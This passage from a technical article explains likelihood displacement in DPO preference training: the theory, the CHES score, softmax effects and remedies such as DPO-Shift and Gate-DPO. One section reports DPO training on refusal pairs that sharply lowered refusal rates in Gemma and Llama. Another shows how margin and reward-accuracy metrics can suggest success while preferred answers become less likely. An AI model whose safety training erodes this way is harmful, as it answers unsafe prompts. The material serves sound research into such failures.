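where $u_z$ is the token's unembedding vector, $u_+$ and $u_-$ are those of the preferred and rejected tokens, $k$ is positive, and $C$ is the same for every such token. The tokens that gain most are those aligned with the difference $u_+ - u_-$. If the two tokens are similar, subtracting one from the other removes most of their shared meaning, and what remains may point somewhere unrelated to the preferred answer.

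### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could undo safety training. They took unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers per prompt. Another model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model broke ties.

For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so training mostly taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Nothing in the training favoured helpfulness over safety, so the drop in refusals wasn't a trade-off between the two.

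To find the pairs responsible, they derived a similarity score from their theory. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's final internal vectors along the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The score, called CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2$$

Researchers trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs from different points in the CHES ranking. Preferred answers lost more log-probability in groups with higher CHES scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring groups. The number of edits separating the two answers in a pair did not predict displacement.

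For the refusal data, they used a length-adjusted version of the score and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores. Training on these pairs prevented the fall in refusals. It also raised refusal rates more than the common remedy of adding a loss term that directly increases the preferred answer's probability. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more. The filter therefore has to discard most of the pairs, at least on data where most pairs contain two similar answers.

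### Success on the margin, failure on the preferred answer

For longer answers, the margin and the preferred answer's probability diverge in the same way. Sasaki and Sato report log-probabilities for GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) measures the changes for Pythia-410M on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues.

| Model | Change in preferred answers | Change in rejected answers | Change in margin |
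|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | −61.1 | −178.0 | +116.9 |
| Pythia-410M | −11.90 | −26.35 | +14.45 |

On these results, a developer could truthfully report that the preferred answers had become more likely relative to the rejected ones, that the loss had fallen, and that "reward accuracy", the share of pairs with a positive margin, had risen. But the models had not become more likely to write the preferred answers, and in the refusal experiment, a model trained to prefer refusals had not learned to refuse more.

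The usual DPO code already logs the preferred answers' implicit reward separately, so it is easy to check whether those answers have become less likely than they were under the reference model. If they have, the reward is below zero.

In Pythia-410M, answers unrelated to either member of the pair lost even more, 27.55 in log-probability, while the model's most likely output gained 5.85. Mouiche and Bahi trace this to the softmax. Suppose that, partway through a rejected answer, the model gives its favourite next token 90%, another sensible token 9.9% and the rejected answer's token 0.1%. A gradient step that lowers the rejected token's log-probability also passes through the normaliser. It therefore raises each other token's logit in proportion to its current probability:

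| Token | Change in logit | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite (90%) | +0.90 | +0.08 |
| Other sensible token (9.9%) | +0.10 | −0.72 |
| Rejected answer's token (0.1%) | −1.00 | −1.82 |

These rates are for a very small step and assume the logits can move freely. The sensible token becomes much less likely even though nobody trained against it. Lowering only the rejected token's raw logit would have made the other two tokens very slightly more likely. The preferred answer's gradient doesn't cancel this effect, because once the two answers diverge, the model predicts their next tokens from different preceding text.

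### Displacement can be harmless

A fall in the preferred answer's probability doesn't necessarily make the model worse. A long answer starts with a tiny probability, so the model would almost never have written it word for word. If the probability moves to equally good answers with different wording, users lose nothing. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved instruction following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often benign in that setting.

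In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2-7B with DPO and found that the average log-probability of the preferred answers fell on held-out data. Yet scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that a judge model scores out of 10, rose from 5.64 to 6.51 for Llama and from 5.88 to 6.88 for Qwen.

Lambert writes that the practical impact of displacement is not well known. Displacement may help explain why reinforcement learning on answers the model has just generated tends to do slightly better than DPO. But Lambert considers the starting model and the data far more important than the choice among DPO-like methods.

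### DPO-Shift and later fixes

Yang and colleagues modify the DPO loss by multiplying the rejected answer's term in the margin by a number $f$ slightly below 1, so training lowers that answer's probability less strongly. Preference datasets often contain near-duplicates, such as "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and "Dan got coke out of the cooler". Lowering the probability of the second also lowers the probability of the first, because they depend on the same parameters in similar ways.

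Their theorem makes this precise. After one training step, the preferred answer's log-probability under DPO-Shift exceeds its value under DPO by

$$(1-f)\; c\; \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x)$$

to first order, where $c$ is positive and the formula is averaged over pairs. The method therefore helps when the two answers' gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of the test pairs. The price is usually a smaller margin. When they tried $f = 1.05$, which strengthens the push, the model soon produced unreadable text.

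With $f = 0.95$, the geometric mean probability per token in the preferred answers was 22%, compared with 5% under DPO. But at this setting, the MT-Bench score was slightly below DPO's for Llama (6.44 versus 6.51) and equal to DPO's for Qwen. Other settings scored higher, up to 6.74 for Llama and 7.04 for Qwen. The preferred answer's probability is therefore no more reliable than the margin as the only measure of quality.

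DPO-Shift also helped much less in the tests by Mouiche and Bahi. They compared several methods on Pythia-410M:

| Method | Change in margin | Change in preferred answers | Change in unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

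IPO aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one. Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards fixed targets, so training is no longer free to lower the probabilities of both answers together. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO weakens the push against a rejected answer only once its typical token probability has dropped to around 10% or less. IPO and Gate-DPO widened the margin equally, but had opposite effects on the preferred answers.

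*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) traces displacement to the penalty for leaving the reference model. It proves that the DPO loss also follows from a different goal whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. For KL divergence, each answer's part of the penalty is smallest when its probability is $1/e$, or 37%, of its original value. If some answer outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as those inside it, the best model for this goal lowers the probability of every answer in the dataset to 37% of its original value or less. This shows that the DPO loss permits displacement but doesn't show that training must produce it. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, uses a penalty that is smallest when the probability hasn't changed.

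*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) focuses on pairs with small margins, which it treats as too noisy for a margin-based loss. For these pairs, it looks for changes to the model that both raise the preferred answer's likelihood and lower the rejected answer's, so a wider margin alone isn't enough.

The Gate-DPO experiments give some evidence that such fixes can improve what the model writes. Mouiche and Bahi had judges compare answers from models trained with and without the gate, across 32 combinations of judge, model, loss and type of gate. The judges consistently favoured the gated models, although the gate had reduced DPO's margin by about 40% in the Pythia-410M tests.
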